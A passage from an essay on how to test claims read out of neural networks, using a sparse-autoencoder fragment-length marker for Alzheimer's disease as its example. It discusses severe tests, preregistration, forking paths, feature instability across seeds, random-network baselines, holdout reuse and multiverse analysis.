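The same formula shows what a small test can establish in Mayo's sense. Suppose each group had 12 people. A study of that size would give a result below 0.78 about 99 per cent of the time if the true AUROC were 0.5, but only 77 per cent of the time if it were 0.7. So the result is a severe test of the claim that the classifier does better than chance on people like these, but not of the claim that its AUROC is above 0.7. It barely tests the claim that Alzheimer's disease shortens fragments, since longer storage of the patients' blood could have given the same result.

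### From a feature to a forecast

A feature inside a network is not yet a forecast about patients. Researchers could turn the fragment-length readout into one in six steps.

1. Name the measurable quantity that the feature stands for. Here it is fragment length, or more exactly the share of fragments shorter than the nucleosome core (147 base pairs, without the linker), which came up unusually often among the variables in Goodfire's simple classifier.
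2. Replace the feature with that quantity. From this point the network plays no part. A laboratory measures the fragments, and a fixed formula turns the measurements into a score. Goodfire's classifier with 11 variables could be the formula, as long as nobody adjusts its weights to the new samples. The share of short fragments alone would be easier to interpret, but Goodfire's write-up gives no AUROC for it.
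3. State the direction, size and interval. Patients should have higher scores than controls, with an AUROC of about 0.78. The interval has to allow for error in both studies. With 12 people per group in the first study and 100 in the second, the combined standard error is $\sqrt{0.096^2+0.033^2}\approx 0.10$. A 90 per cent interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side, so the forecast is an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.95.
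4. State what a rival explanation forecasts. If long storage shortened the fragments, the AUROC should be about 0.5 once storage times are matched.
5. Choose the assay and the sample size. The laboratory should use the same tubes, storage times and sequencing method for both groups. With 100 people per group, the storage explanation predicts a result between 0.42 and 0.58, which doesn't overlap with the forecast. With 12 per group, it predicts anything from 0.26 to 0.74, and many results would fit both explanations.
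6. Write down what counts as failure. Here it would be an AUROC below 0.61. A result above 0.95 would also miss the forecast, and should make the researchers look for a technical difference between the groups.

If the storage explanation were true, the forecast would succeed only about 3 times in 1,000, so a success would nearly eliminate it. But the claim could also be false for some unknown reason. If any AUROC from 0 to 1 is then equally likely, the forecast interval covers a third of the range. A success would have a likelihood ratio of only about 2.7 and would raise a 5 per cent prior for the claim to 12 per cent. The interval is wide because the first study was small. Narrowing it to a tenth of the range would take about 200 people per group in both studies.

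So for this claim, matching the storage times would be more useful than narrowing the interval. Researchers would have to deal with medication, weight and any other plausible rival explanation in the same way. Goodfire's write-up contains no numerical forecast for the larger cohorts the company was testing.

### Sciences that cannot yet forecast numbers

One objection is that most sciences are not like physics. A feature shows which property a network responds to, but not how much that property should differ between sick and healthy people. The forecast of 0.78 doesn't solve this problem, because 0.78 is an earlier measurement, whereas Einstein derived his 1.75 arc-seconds from a theory. If a second study also finds about 0.78, it shows that the association is stable, but many of the associations among Minnesota's teenagers were stable too. To support a mechanism, researchers would have to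 use it to predict something the first study hadn't measured.

Meehl accepted much of this in 1967. He wrote that the situation was "nobody's fault" and that it would be unrealistic to demand precise theories prematurely. In 1978, he recommended that researchers who can't forecast an exact value should still forecast something more specific than a direction, such as a range, an ordering, the peaks and valleys of a curve, or the form of a mathematical function.

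A predicted order can be informative even if no one forecasts a number. Researchers might predict that the share of short fragments is lowest in healthy people, higher in people with mild memory problems and highest in people with dementia. Three groups can come in six orders, so if the claim were false and each order equally likely, the prediction would succeed one time in six. If it succeeds 90 per cent of the time when the claim is true, the likelihood ratio is 5.4, and a correct prediction raises a 5 per cent prior to 22 per cent. The groups would have to be of similar age, since a gradual effect of ageing could produce the same order. Researchers can also predict the shape of a curve, such as the distribution of fragment lengths. If the disease loosened the DNA from its protein spools, they might predict a surplus of fragments below 147 base pairs and a shortage around 167, the length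 that the spool and its linker normally protect.

Even a vague theory may make a numerical forecast that can fail. Meehl describes a theorist who can't say how large a correlation should be but who admits, if pressed, that anything below 0.35 would be hard to reconcile with the theory. Serlin and Lapsley (1985), in *Rationality in Psychological Research*, answered Meehl's paradox in a similar way with their good-enough principle, under which researchers decide beforehand how close to the prediction a result must be. More data then make the test harder for a wrong theory to pass, as in physics.

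In notes for a January 2003 talk, Meehl (2003) still urged psychologists to invent theories strong enough to predict exact values or narrow intervals. Others doubt that pass-or-fail testing is the right approach at all. *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, agrees that the paradox is important but favours continually building and improving models.

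Mayo argues that a claim can face a severe test without forecasting a number, as long as the test would probably have exposed the particular way the claim might be wrong. If researchers are worried about errors from storage, a study with matched storage times can severely test the fragment-length claim even if they forecast only a direction. But passing a test for one error doesn't entitle them to say that the whole theory has survived. Not requiring a number makes Mayo's standard easier to apply in a young science than Meehl's, but the standard depends on someone thinking of the right errors, which may be the hardest part when the claim was read out of a network trained on billions of DNA fragments.

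Meehl and Mayo also disagree about failed tests. Meehl complained that investigators count a significant result in favour of their theory but blame a non-significant one on a weak experiment, which amounts to "heads I win, tails you lose". Mayo replies that this can be reasonable, because an experiment with little chance of detecting an effect shows little when it doesn't find one. If the true AUROC of the fragment-length classifier is 0.65, a study with 12 people per group would reach significance at the 5 per cent level in a one-sided test about a third of the time, so failure would mean very little. With 100 per group it would do so about 98 per cent of the time, and failure would be strong evidence against the claim. Meehl would have accepted this arithmetic. He compared researchers who run studies that are too small to chemists who know that 40 per cent of their litmus papers give the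 wrong colour, and pointed out that sample size is one of the few problems in psychology that are easy to fix.

Even with a larger sample, a failed forecast can be blamed on something other than the theory. The forecast also depends on other assumptions, such as that the laboratory measured lengths correctly and that the clinicians made the right diagnoses, and any of these could be wrong. The astronomers of 1919 faced the same problem when a third instrument gave about 0.93 arc-seconds, close to the Newtonian value. They discounted it on the grounds that the sun's heat had distorted the mirror.

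In *Appraising and Amending Theories*, Meehl argues that scientists may protect a theory from a failed prediction by blaming the other assumptions if the theory has "money in the bank", meaning that it has already made risky predictions that came true. They should also be able to test the new excuse separately. A claim just read out of a neural network has no such record. If its first numerical forecast fails in a large enough study, there is little reason to rescue it, particularly when the analyst has thousands of other features to choose from.

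## The view that the analysis must be fixed before the data are seen

A numerical forecast is only risky if the researchers can't change the analysis after seeing the result. Suppose a team predicts that a fragment-length score will reach an AUROC of at least 0.61 in a new cohort, but it reaches 0.57. Someone then notices that a few of the patients had also had strokes and one hospital used different tubes. Without those samples, the AUROC is 0.63. Both exclusions are reasonable, and the team may be sincere, but nobody would have looked for samples to exclude if the first result had been 0.64.

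Some researchers conclude that a test counts only if the team wrote down the whole analysis before anyone saw the results. Medical researchers register clinical trials this way, and psychologists adopted the practice after many of their published findings failed to replicate.

### Forking paths

Forking paths are the many analysis choices that researchers could have made differently had the data looked different. The phrase comes from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, who wrote about a "garden of forking paths" in 2013. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) explains that researchers in this situation make their decisions implicitly, relying on common sense and the data in front of them.

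Even if a researcher runs only one analysis, her chance of a false positive is higher than the 5 per cent her threshold suggests if she chose that analysis after looking at the data, because she would have chosen another had the data come out differently. She can't correct for this by counting her tests, because she never ran the others. The psychologists Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn published an article on the subject in 2011 with the subtitle "Undisclosed Flexibility in Data Collection and Analysis Allows Presenting Anything as Significant".

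A study that starts from a readout has more forks than most.

| Choice | Options an analyst could defend |
|---|---|
| Layer | The middle of the network, the last layer, or several layers together |
| SAE size | 16,000 features or 131,000 |
| Random seed | Any number |
| Attribution method | Gradient attribution, or deleting each feature and measuring how the output changes |
| Threshold | The top 9 features or the top 50 |
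| Name of the feature | "Short fragments", "fragments shorter than a nucleosome" or "fragments from dying cells" |
| Baseline | Guessing, a classifier that uses known markers, or the same method on an untrained network |
| Cohort | Which patients to test, and which of them to exclude |

With only two options for each of these eight choices, there are 256 possible analyses. If the claim is false and each analysis has a 5 per cent chance of supporting it, about 13 will do so on average. The analyses all use the same people, so their results will tend to agree, but the chance that at least one supports the claim is still well above 5 per cent.

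Choices in the analysis also change what a result seems to mean. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study that predicted how far social media posts would spread. With the same data and model, accuracy was close to 100 per cent when the task was to predict whether a post would get at least ten reposts, but the model explained about 35 per cent of the variation when the task was to predict the number of reposts. Very few posts get ten reposts, so a model that always answered "no" to the first task would also have been right nearly every time.

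### How much seeds and baselines matter

The random seed sets an SAE's initial weights, and an analyst has no reason to prefer one seed to another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same layer of a small language model, Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order but different seeds. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible on average. They did this once by comparing encoders and once by comparing decoders, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each comparison. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles.) Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. For an SAE with 131,000 features trained on a larger model,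 Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Not all of these were noise. One responded to abbreviated names of places and institutions in legal citations, and its label predicted its activity well. The closest feature in another SAE responded to punctuation marks. Larger SAEs shared fewer features, and longer training increased the overlap. SAEs with an older design were more stable, and earlier studies of smaller SAEs had found that over 90 per cent of features were shared.

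A more recent study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), found less instability, though it used a looser matching rule that compared only decoders. Across 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2, a feature reappeared in another SAE about 75 per cent of the time on average. Most features came back in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to superficial things such as parts of words. Deleting them did little damage to the SAE's reconstructions, even when the researchers deleted four times as many unstable features as stable ones. But together the unstable features covered much the same region of the network's activations in every run, so each SAE seems to divide that region differently.

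An unstable feature can still suggest a true claim, and testing that claim doesn't require the SAE. But each new seed produces new candidate hypotheses. Nine Pythia SAEs with 32,768 features each would contain more than 100,000 features that appear only once. An analyst who retrains until something interesting turns up has searched through far more hypotheses than readers would know from seeing only the last SAE.

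Whether there is a finding can depend on the choice of baseline. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because it didn't correct for the number of places tested, a standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to emotion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from neural networks. Probes, SAEs and attribution methods can produce plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and so have learned nothing.

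The remedy it proposes is to run the same method on many random copies of the network. Let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the score on the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, and let $B$ be the number of random copies. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + (\text{number of random copies that score at least } T_{\text{obs}})}{B+1}$$

If none of 20 random copies matches the trained network, $\hat{p}$ is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The article's experiment used probes on the layers of the language model BERT to predict whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random copies. Random layers pass on much of the information in the words, and probes can use it. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did better than probes on the random copies.

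An analyst would therefore report that BERT represents sentiment if the baseline were guessing, but not if it were random networks. Comparing a trained network with random ones tests what the network has learned, not whether a claim about the world is true. For example, a probe might recover fragment length from an untrained copy of Pleiades, because length is a property of the input. That wouldn't be evidence against fragment length as a marker of Alzheimer's disease, but it would mean that recovering length from the trained model doesn't show that the model learned it in training.

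### How repeated looks wear out a held-out set

None of these choices can bias a test on data that nobody has seen. Bias becomes a risk when researchers look at the held-out results, change something and look again.

Hoeffding's bound on the error of a held-out test assumes that the analyst fixed the rule before seeing the test data. If she fixes ten rules in advance, she can multiply the bound by ten. With 1,000 people in the test set, the chance that at least one of the ten measured accuracies is wrong by 5 points or more is then at most 13.5 per cent. This correction doesn't work if she chooses each rule after seeing the results of the previous ones.

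Suppose that 101 features have nothing to do with a disease, so that diagnosing from any one of them is right half the time. An analyst tries each feature on the same 1,000 held-out people, reverses the diagnoses of any feature that scores below 50 per cent, and then diagnoses each person by a majority vote of the features. The vote will be right about 60 per cent of the time on those 1,000 people but only half the time on anyone else, even though she used the held-out data only to see whether each feature scored above or below half. Had she fixed the vote beforehand, the chance of its accuracy on the 1,000 people differing from its true accuracy by 10 percentage points or more would have been at most $2e^{-20}$, or about 4 in a billion.

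Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that lets analysts use a held-out set many times. Analysts can study the training data freely, but only a program can read the held-out data.

1. Before starting, the team chooses a threshold $T$, a noise level and a budget $B$. The program adds a little random noise to the threshold.
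2. The analyst submits a question whose answer is an average between 0 and 1, such as the accuracy of a diagnostic rule.
3. The program computes the average on the training data and on the held-out data.
4. If the two differ by less than the threshold (plus fresh noise), the program returns the training average. The analyst learns only that her rule did not overfit.
5. If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out average with some noise added, reduces the budget by one and draws new noise for the threshold.
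6. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

In the example, suppose that the training set also has 1,000 people and the threshold is 5 points. For nearly every single feature, the scores on the two sets are within 5 points of each other, so the program returns the training score. The analyst uses these scores to decide which features to reverse, and her vote scores 60 per cent on the training data but about 50 per cent on the held-out data. The program detects the gap and returns roughly 50 per cent, which is correct, and she has used one unit of her budget.

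The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques that limit how much any output can reveal about one person's data. Dwork and colleagues proved that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that the number of overfitted rules stays below roughly the square of that size. The constants are less encouraging. With the settings in their theorem, the program answers $m$ questions to within $\tau$, with probability $1-\beta$, if the number of held-out people is at least

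$$n = \frac{1536\,B\,\ln(4m/\beta)}{\tau^2}$$

For 100 questions, a budget of 10, a margin of 10 points and 95 per cent confidence, the theorem shows that a held-out set of about 14 million people is sufficient. Smaller sets may work in practice, but the theorem gives no guarantee for a clinical cohort of a few hundred. *A Rademacher Complexity Based Method for Controlling Power and Confidence Level* (2019) points out that the analyst also has to fix the number of questions and the budget before asking the first question. The algorithm therefore doesn't remove the need to plan ahead. With a small cohort, it is safer to open the held-out data only once.

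### Preregistration and registered reports

Van Miltenburg and colleagues describe the usual procedure for preregistering a study.

1. The researchers fill in a form. The one from the website AsPredicted asks whether any data exist yet, what the hypothesis is, how they will measure the outcome, which groups they will compare, exactly which analyses they will run, whom they will exclude and how large the sample will be. They can add anything else they want to fix. Stating the sample size stops them from collecting data until the result looks right.
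2. They upload the form to a site that stamps it with the date. They can keep it private until they publish.
3. They collect or open the data and carry out the plan.
4. They report every planned analysis, explain any departure from the plan, and label everything else as exploratory.

A registered report adds peer review to this, and splits the review into two stages.

1. The researchers send a journal their introduction, methods and planned analysis before they have results.
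2. Reviewers criticise the plan, and the researchers revise it while they can still correct mistakes in the design.
3. The journal accepts the article in principle, which means that it promises to publish the results whatever they are, as long as the researchers follow the plan.
4. The researchers do the study and write it up.
5. Reviewers check that they followed the plan and that their conclusions follow from the results. They can't reject the article because the answer is disappointing.

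Preregistration lets readers see when researchers change an analysis to suit the data. A registered report also removes editors' temptation to publish only positive results. Under either system, a researcher determined to cheat could still register a study after running it, or register several plans and mention only the successful one. A vague plan also lets researchers make choices about the analysis after seeing the data.

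Gelman and Loken doubted that preregistration would suit most of their own work, because "our most important hypotheses could never have been formulated ahead of time". They still recommended a preregistered replication when researchers can collect more data. Researchers who read hypotheses out of a neural network can follow similar advice by splitting their data, using one part to find the hypotheses and the other to test them.

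### A model preregistration for a readout study

An archive might hold blood samples from 600 people at six hospitals. At each hospital, 50 of them have Alzheimer's disease and 50 don't. The plan below follows Hofman and colleagues, who have researchers register twice, once before training a model and once before testing it. The team searches for a claim in the data from two hospitals, estimates the size of the effect in two more, and tests the claim in the last two. Someone outside the team keeps the diagnoses from the last two hospitals.

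| Item | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| **Registered before the search** | |
| Question | Which measurable property of DNA in the blood, suggested by the network, differs between people with and without Alzheimer's disease? |
| Data | Hospitals 1 and 2 for the search, 3 and 4 for the estimate, 5 and 6 for the test. Nobody appears in more than one part, and the network's training data include none of the 600 people. |
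| Access | Nobody on the team has seen a diagnosis or a summary result from hospitals 5 and 6. |
| Search | Any layer, SAE size or attribution method. The team trains every SAE with five seeds, keeps a log of all of them, and prefers features that reappear in at least four. |
| **Registered before the test** | |
| Claim | People with Alzheimer's disease have a larger share of DNA fragments shorter than 147 base pairs in their blood than people of the same age without it. |
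| Score | The share of fragments below 147 base pairs, computed by the attached script. |
| Exclusions | Samples with fewer than 10 million fragments, and samples stored for more than five years. No others. |
| Test | One AUROC for everyone who remains in hospitals 5 and 6. |
| Forecast | The AUROC was 0.70 in hospitals 3 and 4, so it should be between 0.61 and 0.79 in hospitals 5 and 6. |
| Failure | An AUROC below 0.61. The team will publish it and won't test another version of the claim on these people. |
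| Other analyses | Results by age and sex, labelled exploratory. |

The team leaves the search almost unrestricted and keeps a log so that readers can see how many candidates it went through. The estimate comes from hospitals 3 and 4 because the score in the hospitals the team searched would be too high. With 100 people per group in each part, the standard error of each AUROC is about 0.037. The two errors combine to 0.052, which gives the 90 per cent interval in the forecast.

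The team also needs a way to prove that it didn't edit the plan afterwards. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of how language models make sign errors in mathematics, divided its data into a discovery part and a held-out part, wrote a preregistration for each model, and locked each one with a Git commit, a snapshot of files whose identifier changes if anyone alters them. Each commit contained the predictions (with a numerical pass mark for each confirmatory one), the untouched test data, and the layers chosen using the discovery data. People can backdate a commit, so a public registry that stamps the date itself is better evidence. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a set of preregistered studies of a language model tuned for longevity research, froze its plans carefully, but in a repository that wasn't public, so readers had to take the dates on trust.

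### Evidence that registration changes results

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. They found that the results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the registered reports. They suggest that registered reports reduce publication bias, false positives from flexible analysis, or both.

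The gap could have other causes. Nobody assigned the studies to the two formats at random, and researchers may choose a registered report when they expect a negative result or want to repeat a finding they doubt. Fewer of the hypotheses in registered reports would then be true. Since the format changes both the analysis and the journal's decision, the comparison also can't separate their effects. Two years later, O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, still wrote that there was relatively little evidence on whether the format works as intended, and set out to compare registered reports with closely matched ordinary ones.

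The figure of 96 per cent is suspicious even without the comparison. A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers were true and researchers had reported every study, the average power would have to be about 96 per cent to produce that many positive results. Meehl's typical study, with 37 people in each group, had a power of 64 per cent. So it is very likely that many negative results went unpublished, or that flexible analysis turned some of them positive. The 44 per cent is easier to believe. If the registered reports had a power of 80 per cent, it would mean that about half of their hypotheses were true.

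### Attempts in machine learning

Preregistration is still rare in machine learning. In 2021, Van Miltenburg and colleagues found that only four papers in the main archive of research on language processing mentioned it, and they knew of no journal in that field that offered registered reports. Two workshops at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, tried something similar in 2020 and 2021. Authors submitted proposals without results and ran the experiments after reviewers accepted the proposals. At least one journal, the *ACM Transactions on Recommender Systems*, accepts preregistered studies, according to *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023).

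Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use their two-phase form. Each had 90 minutes to predict depression in teenagers from a survey. Beforehand, the students received the data with the outcomes shuffled, so they could examine each variable but not its relation to depression. Several needed reminders to commit to a choice before training a model. One student decided during training that their method for filling in missing answers was wrong, but kept to the plan.

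The researchers then asked what the students would do if a model scored worse on the test data than they had expected. Three said they would respect the plan. The other three described going back to the test data, for example by shrinking the model or changing its settings and trying again. Unless they reported this in full, the final score would be too high. Six students from one university can't show how common the habit is, and there was no comparison group without the form. Still, half of these students proposed reusing the test data even though they were trained in machine learning and the session was about this mistake.

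Interpretability researchers have begun to discuss similar rules. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that they report how uncertain their explanations are, test them against random networks and preregister analyses, though it exempts exploratory work from its framework. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, start from two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour in a network. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for replications, criticisms and negative results, from which the field could develop guidelines for auditing a study, rather than a checklist that certifies it as correct. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*,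 deal more directly with claims about the world. They argue that a mechanism in a model is only a source of hypotheses about the world, and that testing them takes evidence independent of the interpretability analysis and, if possible, of the model.

Several preregistered studies of the insides of language models appeared in 2026, and their predictions often failed. Without registration, the researchers could have quietly rewritten those predictions. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) tested a prediction about the geometry of SAE features in Google's Gemma model and found the opposite. *HiPACE* (2026) registered a measure of how SAE features absorb one another's cases, and it also pointed the wrong way. The researchers traced the problem to a flaw in the measure, developed a replacement on one part of the data and froze it before scoring the rest. *Copied, Mixed or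 Computed?* (2026) includes a table that labels each analysis as preregistered, exploratory, post hoc or a pilot, so readers can easily see how much weight to give each result.

All these studies test claims about models. There seems to be no published preregistered test of a claim about the world that came from an SAE. The closest is probably Ludwig and Mullainathan's study of mug shots, which used a locked sample.

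## The view that exploration should stay free

Some researchers aren't troubled that preregistered tests of readouts are rare. They think registration addresses the wrong problem, and that making it standard would discourage the open-ended searching that produces hypotheses. Most of them accept that claims need testing, but they doubt that registering a plan in advance makes the test better, and they propose other ways to expose weak results.

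### Vague theories

If someone guessed the outcome of an experiment at random and turned out to be right, nobody would trust the theory behind the guess, and registering the guess beforehand wouldn't make the theory more trustworthy. The psychologists Aba Szollosi, Chris Donkin and five colleagues used this example in a draft titled "Preregistration is redundant, at best", which they published in 2020 as *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* They argue that a statistical test is only as informative as the match between the statistical model and the theory, which registration doesn't improve. A strong theory would dictate which comparisons to make, so researchers wouldn't have to choose among many analyses.

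Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, a psychologist who promotes preregistration, answered the draft sentence by sentence in *A Breakdown of "Preregistration is Redundant, at Best"*, on the blog Bayesian Spectacles. He agreed that registration can't make up for a weak theory, but said its purpose is to stop researchers from unwittingly biasing results towards the hypothesis they like. Even astrophysicists, who have much stronger theories than psychologists, often keep analysts from seeing the real data until they have settled the analysis. He challenged the critics to name a psychological theory that leaves no room for alternative analyses.

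Donkin and Szollosi, in *Unpacking the Disagreement*, replied that a reliable correlation is of little use until someone can explain it. If two columns in an unlabelled data set correlate strongly, nobody can say where else the correlation should appear without knowing what the columns contain. An unnamed SAE feature that correlates with a diagnosis has the same problem. They also pointed out that researchers' preferences already influence their choice of question and study design, which registration does not prevent.

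This is a good argument against treating registration as a mark of quality, but a weaker one for doing without it, because someone who reads a hypothesis out of a network has hardly any theory to limit the analysis. Goodfire's researchers, for example, were not following a theory when they summarised fragment lengths in seven ways and converted the results to ranks.

### Searching and testing on the same data

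A more technical objection is that the validity of a test doesn't depend on when anyone wrote the hypothesis down. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (Devezer, Navarro and colleagues, 2021) shows that researchers can even test a hypothesis on the same data they took it from, as long as they correct for having done so.

For example, an analyst compares fragment lengths in two groups using a one-sided test, which is significant at the 5 per cent level if the standardised difference $Z$ is above 1.645. If she chooses the direction after seeing which group has the higher average, she will find a significant difference 10 per cent of the time when none exists, because a large difference either way now counts. To correct for this, she calculates the probability given the choice she made. The new threshold $c$ has to satisfy

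$$P(Z \ge c \mid Z > 0) = \frac{P(Z \ge c)}{P(Z > 0)} = 2P(Z \ge c) = 0.05$$

This gives a threshold of 1.96 and brings the error rate back to 5 per cent. In a simulation with a million repetitions, Devezer and colleagues found that tests with this kind of correction were valid, although nobody had fixed the hypothesis beforehand. Tests that followed a fixed plan were invalid when the plan wrongly assumed that the data were normally distributed. So researchers who register a bad analysis and stick to it can do worse than researchers who look at the data first and correct for having done so.

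The mathematics is right, but an analyst can only correct for a search she can describe. If she tested 1,000 features and kept the best, she could divide the 5 per cent threshold by 1,000, which raises the one-sided z cut-off to about 3.9. If she browsed several SAEs and stopped at a feature that struck her as interesting, she followed no rule that she could correct for. The easy solution is to test the feature on new data. Error Statistics' *Promises and Pitfalls of Preregistration* (2024) notes that testing a data-driven discovery on new data doesn't count as data-dredging.

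Devezer and colleagues accept that registration has other benefits, such as a record of studies that is relatively free from publication bias. *Why I like preregistration (and it's not about p-hacking)* (2025), a post on Gelman's blog, favors preregistration but accepts that good science doesn't require it. The post describes two cases in which differences between the registered plan and the published analysis cast doubt on the published claims.

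### Young fields

In a young field, researchers often don't know which questions are worth asking. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents the debate as a dialogue between two invented philosophers, Zeny, who favours preregistration, and Socart, who doubts it. Socart gives the example of a study of a version of BERT trained on many languages. It found that the model could identify translations, and that it transferred what it had learned best between languages with similar grammars. Socart asks how the researchers could have foreseen these findings, or even known which properties of languages would matter.

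Zeny replies that researchers wouldn't have to register exploratory work. But if registration brings prestige and helps papers get accepted, supervisors will steer students towards safe, confirmatory projects. Zeny says she would welcome that bias. Whether she is right depends on whether a field has too many untested hypotheses or too few good ones. Interpretability researchers seem to have plenty of untested ones, since a sparse autoencoder can produce thousands of features in an afternoon.

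Socart also worries that researchers who have publicly committed to a prediction will defend it more stubbornly, and that registering an idea discourages others from pursuing it, so the field loses a replication. Socart gives no data for either claim. Registration takes time, which Lakens (2025), in *Preregistration*, lists as the main barrier to its use. Sarafoglou, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow*, surveyed 355 researchers, who mostly viewed its effects positively but also reported more work. But 299 of them had already used preregistration, so the survey is weaker evidence about people who avoid it.

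As a compromise, Søgaard and colleagues propose requiring registration only for confirmatory research where mistakes could do serious harm. They think registration is less urgent where others can quickly replicate a result and a false positive wastes only computing time. Researchers could then explore a language model's features without registering, but they would have to register a test of a blood marker for Alzheimer's disease, because the rule covers medical applications.

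### Experiments that cost a dollar

Preregistering a study means little if the researchers have already run it. The economists John Horton, Apostolos Filippas and Benjamin Manning doubted in 2023 that preregistration has much benefit when an experiment on a language model costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Anyone could run several versions and register only the one that worked.

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) answers that the low cost of these experiments makes registration more necessary. When every experiment requires recruiting and paying people, researchers can't afford to try thousands of versions. To show what happens without that limit, she tested whether language models are prone to anchoring, the human tendency to let an arbitrary number pull an estimate towards it. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between anchor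 and answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 versions of the experiment. The anchoring index is typically 0.3 to 0.6 in humans, but across her versions it ranged from below zero to above 1. A researcher could have chosen versions that showed human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse.

Vaccaro's registration form requires researchers to report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and to confirm that they haven't started collecting data. She admits that a dishonest researcher can still lie, but the lie is then on record and easier to expose.

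For readouts, the dollar objection applies more to the search than to the test. A team cannot secretly recruit 200 volunteers, wait for their diagnoses and then register the study as new. But if the diagnoses are already in an archive, the team could run the test in seconds before registering it, so the registration date proves little unless someone outside the team holds the diagnoses.

### Running every reasonable analysis

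Researchers could run all the reasonable analyses and report the spread of results, instead of committing to one. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues call this a multiverse analysis in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016). They started from a published result, which they discuss in slides for a 2019 talk of the same title. It linked women's religiosity to a combination of their fertility and whether they were single, with a p-value of 0.012. The original researchers had to decide which women counted as single and which as highly fertile, and other decisions would have produced a different data set from the same answers.

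The analyst lists the defensible options for each choice, combines them in every way that makes sense, and runs the same test on each combination. The invented example below does this for the share of short DNA fragments in 50 people with Alzheimer's disease and 50 without. It has three choices with two options each, and the entries are AUROCs.

| Short means below | Regions of the genome | Not adjusted for age | Adjusted for age |
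|---|---|---|---|
| 147 base pairs | All | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 147 base pairs | Selected | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 167 base pairs | All | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 167 base pairs | Selected | 0.65 | 0.58 |

With groups of this size, an AUROC has to be above about 0.61 to be significant, so six of the eight analyses support the claim. The median AUROC is 0.645, but a team that published only the best analysis would have reported 0.72. Moving the cut-off from 147 to 167 lowers the AUROC by 0.07 on average, and adjusting for age lowers it by 0.06, but the choice of regions changes it by only 0.02.

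*Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) adds a graph that lines up the results to show which choices drive them, and a test of all the analyses together. *Inference with specification curve analysis*, a guide to a statistics package hosted on R-universe, explains how the test works.

1. For each analysis, the program removes the estimated effect from the outcome, so that the true effect in the altered data is zero.
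2. It draws a random sample of people from the data set, with replacement, and uses the same people for every analysis. This keeps the results as closely related as they were in the real data.
3. It reruns every analysis on that sample.
4. It repeats the last two steps, for example 1,000 times, and checks how often the median effect is as extreme as the real one.

For the table, the analyst could shuffle the diagnoses among the 100 people instead of altering the outcome. If 5 of 1,000 shuffles gave a median at least as far from 0.5 as 0.645, the p-value would be about 0.005. This single p-value treats the eight analyses as one piece of evidence, as it should, because they all use the same people. Simonsohn and colleagues applied the method to three findings from two papers, one on discrimination against people with distinctively Black names and one on whether hurricanes with female names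 have different effects. One finding was robust, one was weak and one wasn't robust at all.

A multiverse analysis can catch a result that depends on an arbitrary choice, but not a fault in the data. If the clinics had stored the patients' blood for longer, all eight analyses would contain the same error, and their agreement would make the claim look stronger than it is. The options also aren't always equally good. If the patients are older and age shortens fragments, the unadjusted analyses are wrong, and including them raises the median.

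Analysts also decide which options to include. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) points out that they can do this selectively, and proposes crowdsourcing the set of analyses to prevent it. Vaccaro suggests registering the set in advance, along with the rule for combining the results, which would make multiverse analysis a form of preregistration instead of an alternative to it.

### Repeating the readout with other seeds and models

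An analyst can also repeat the search by retraining the SAE with other random seeds and keeping the features that appear in most runs. To match features between two different networks, she can put the same DNA fragments through both and look for pairs of features that respond to the same fragments. She can't match them by their directions, because a direction in one network has no meaning in the other.

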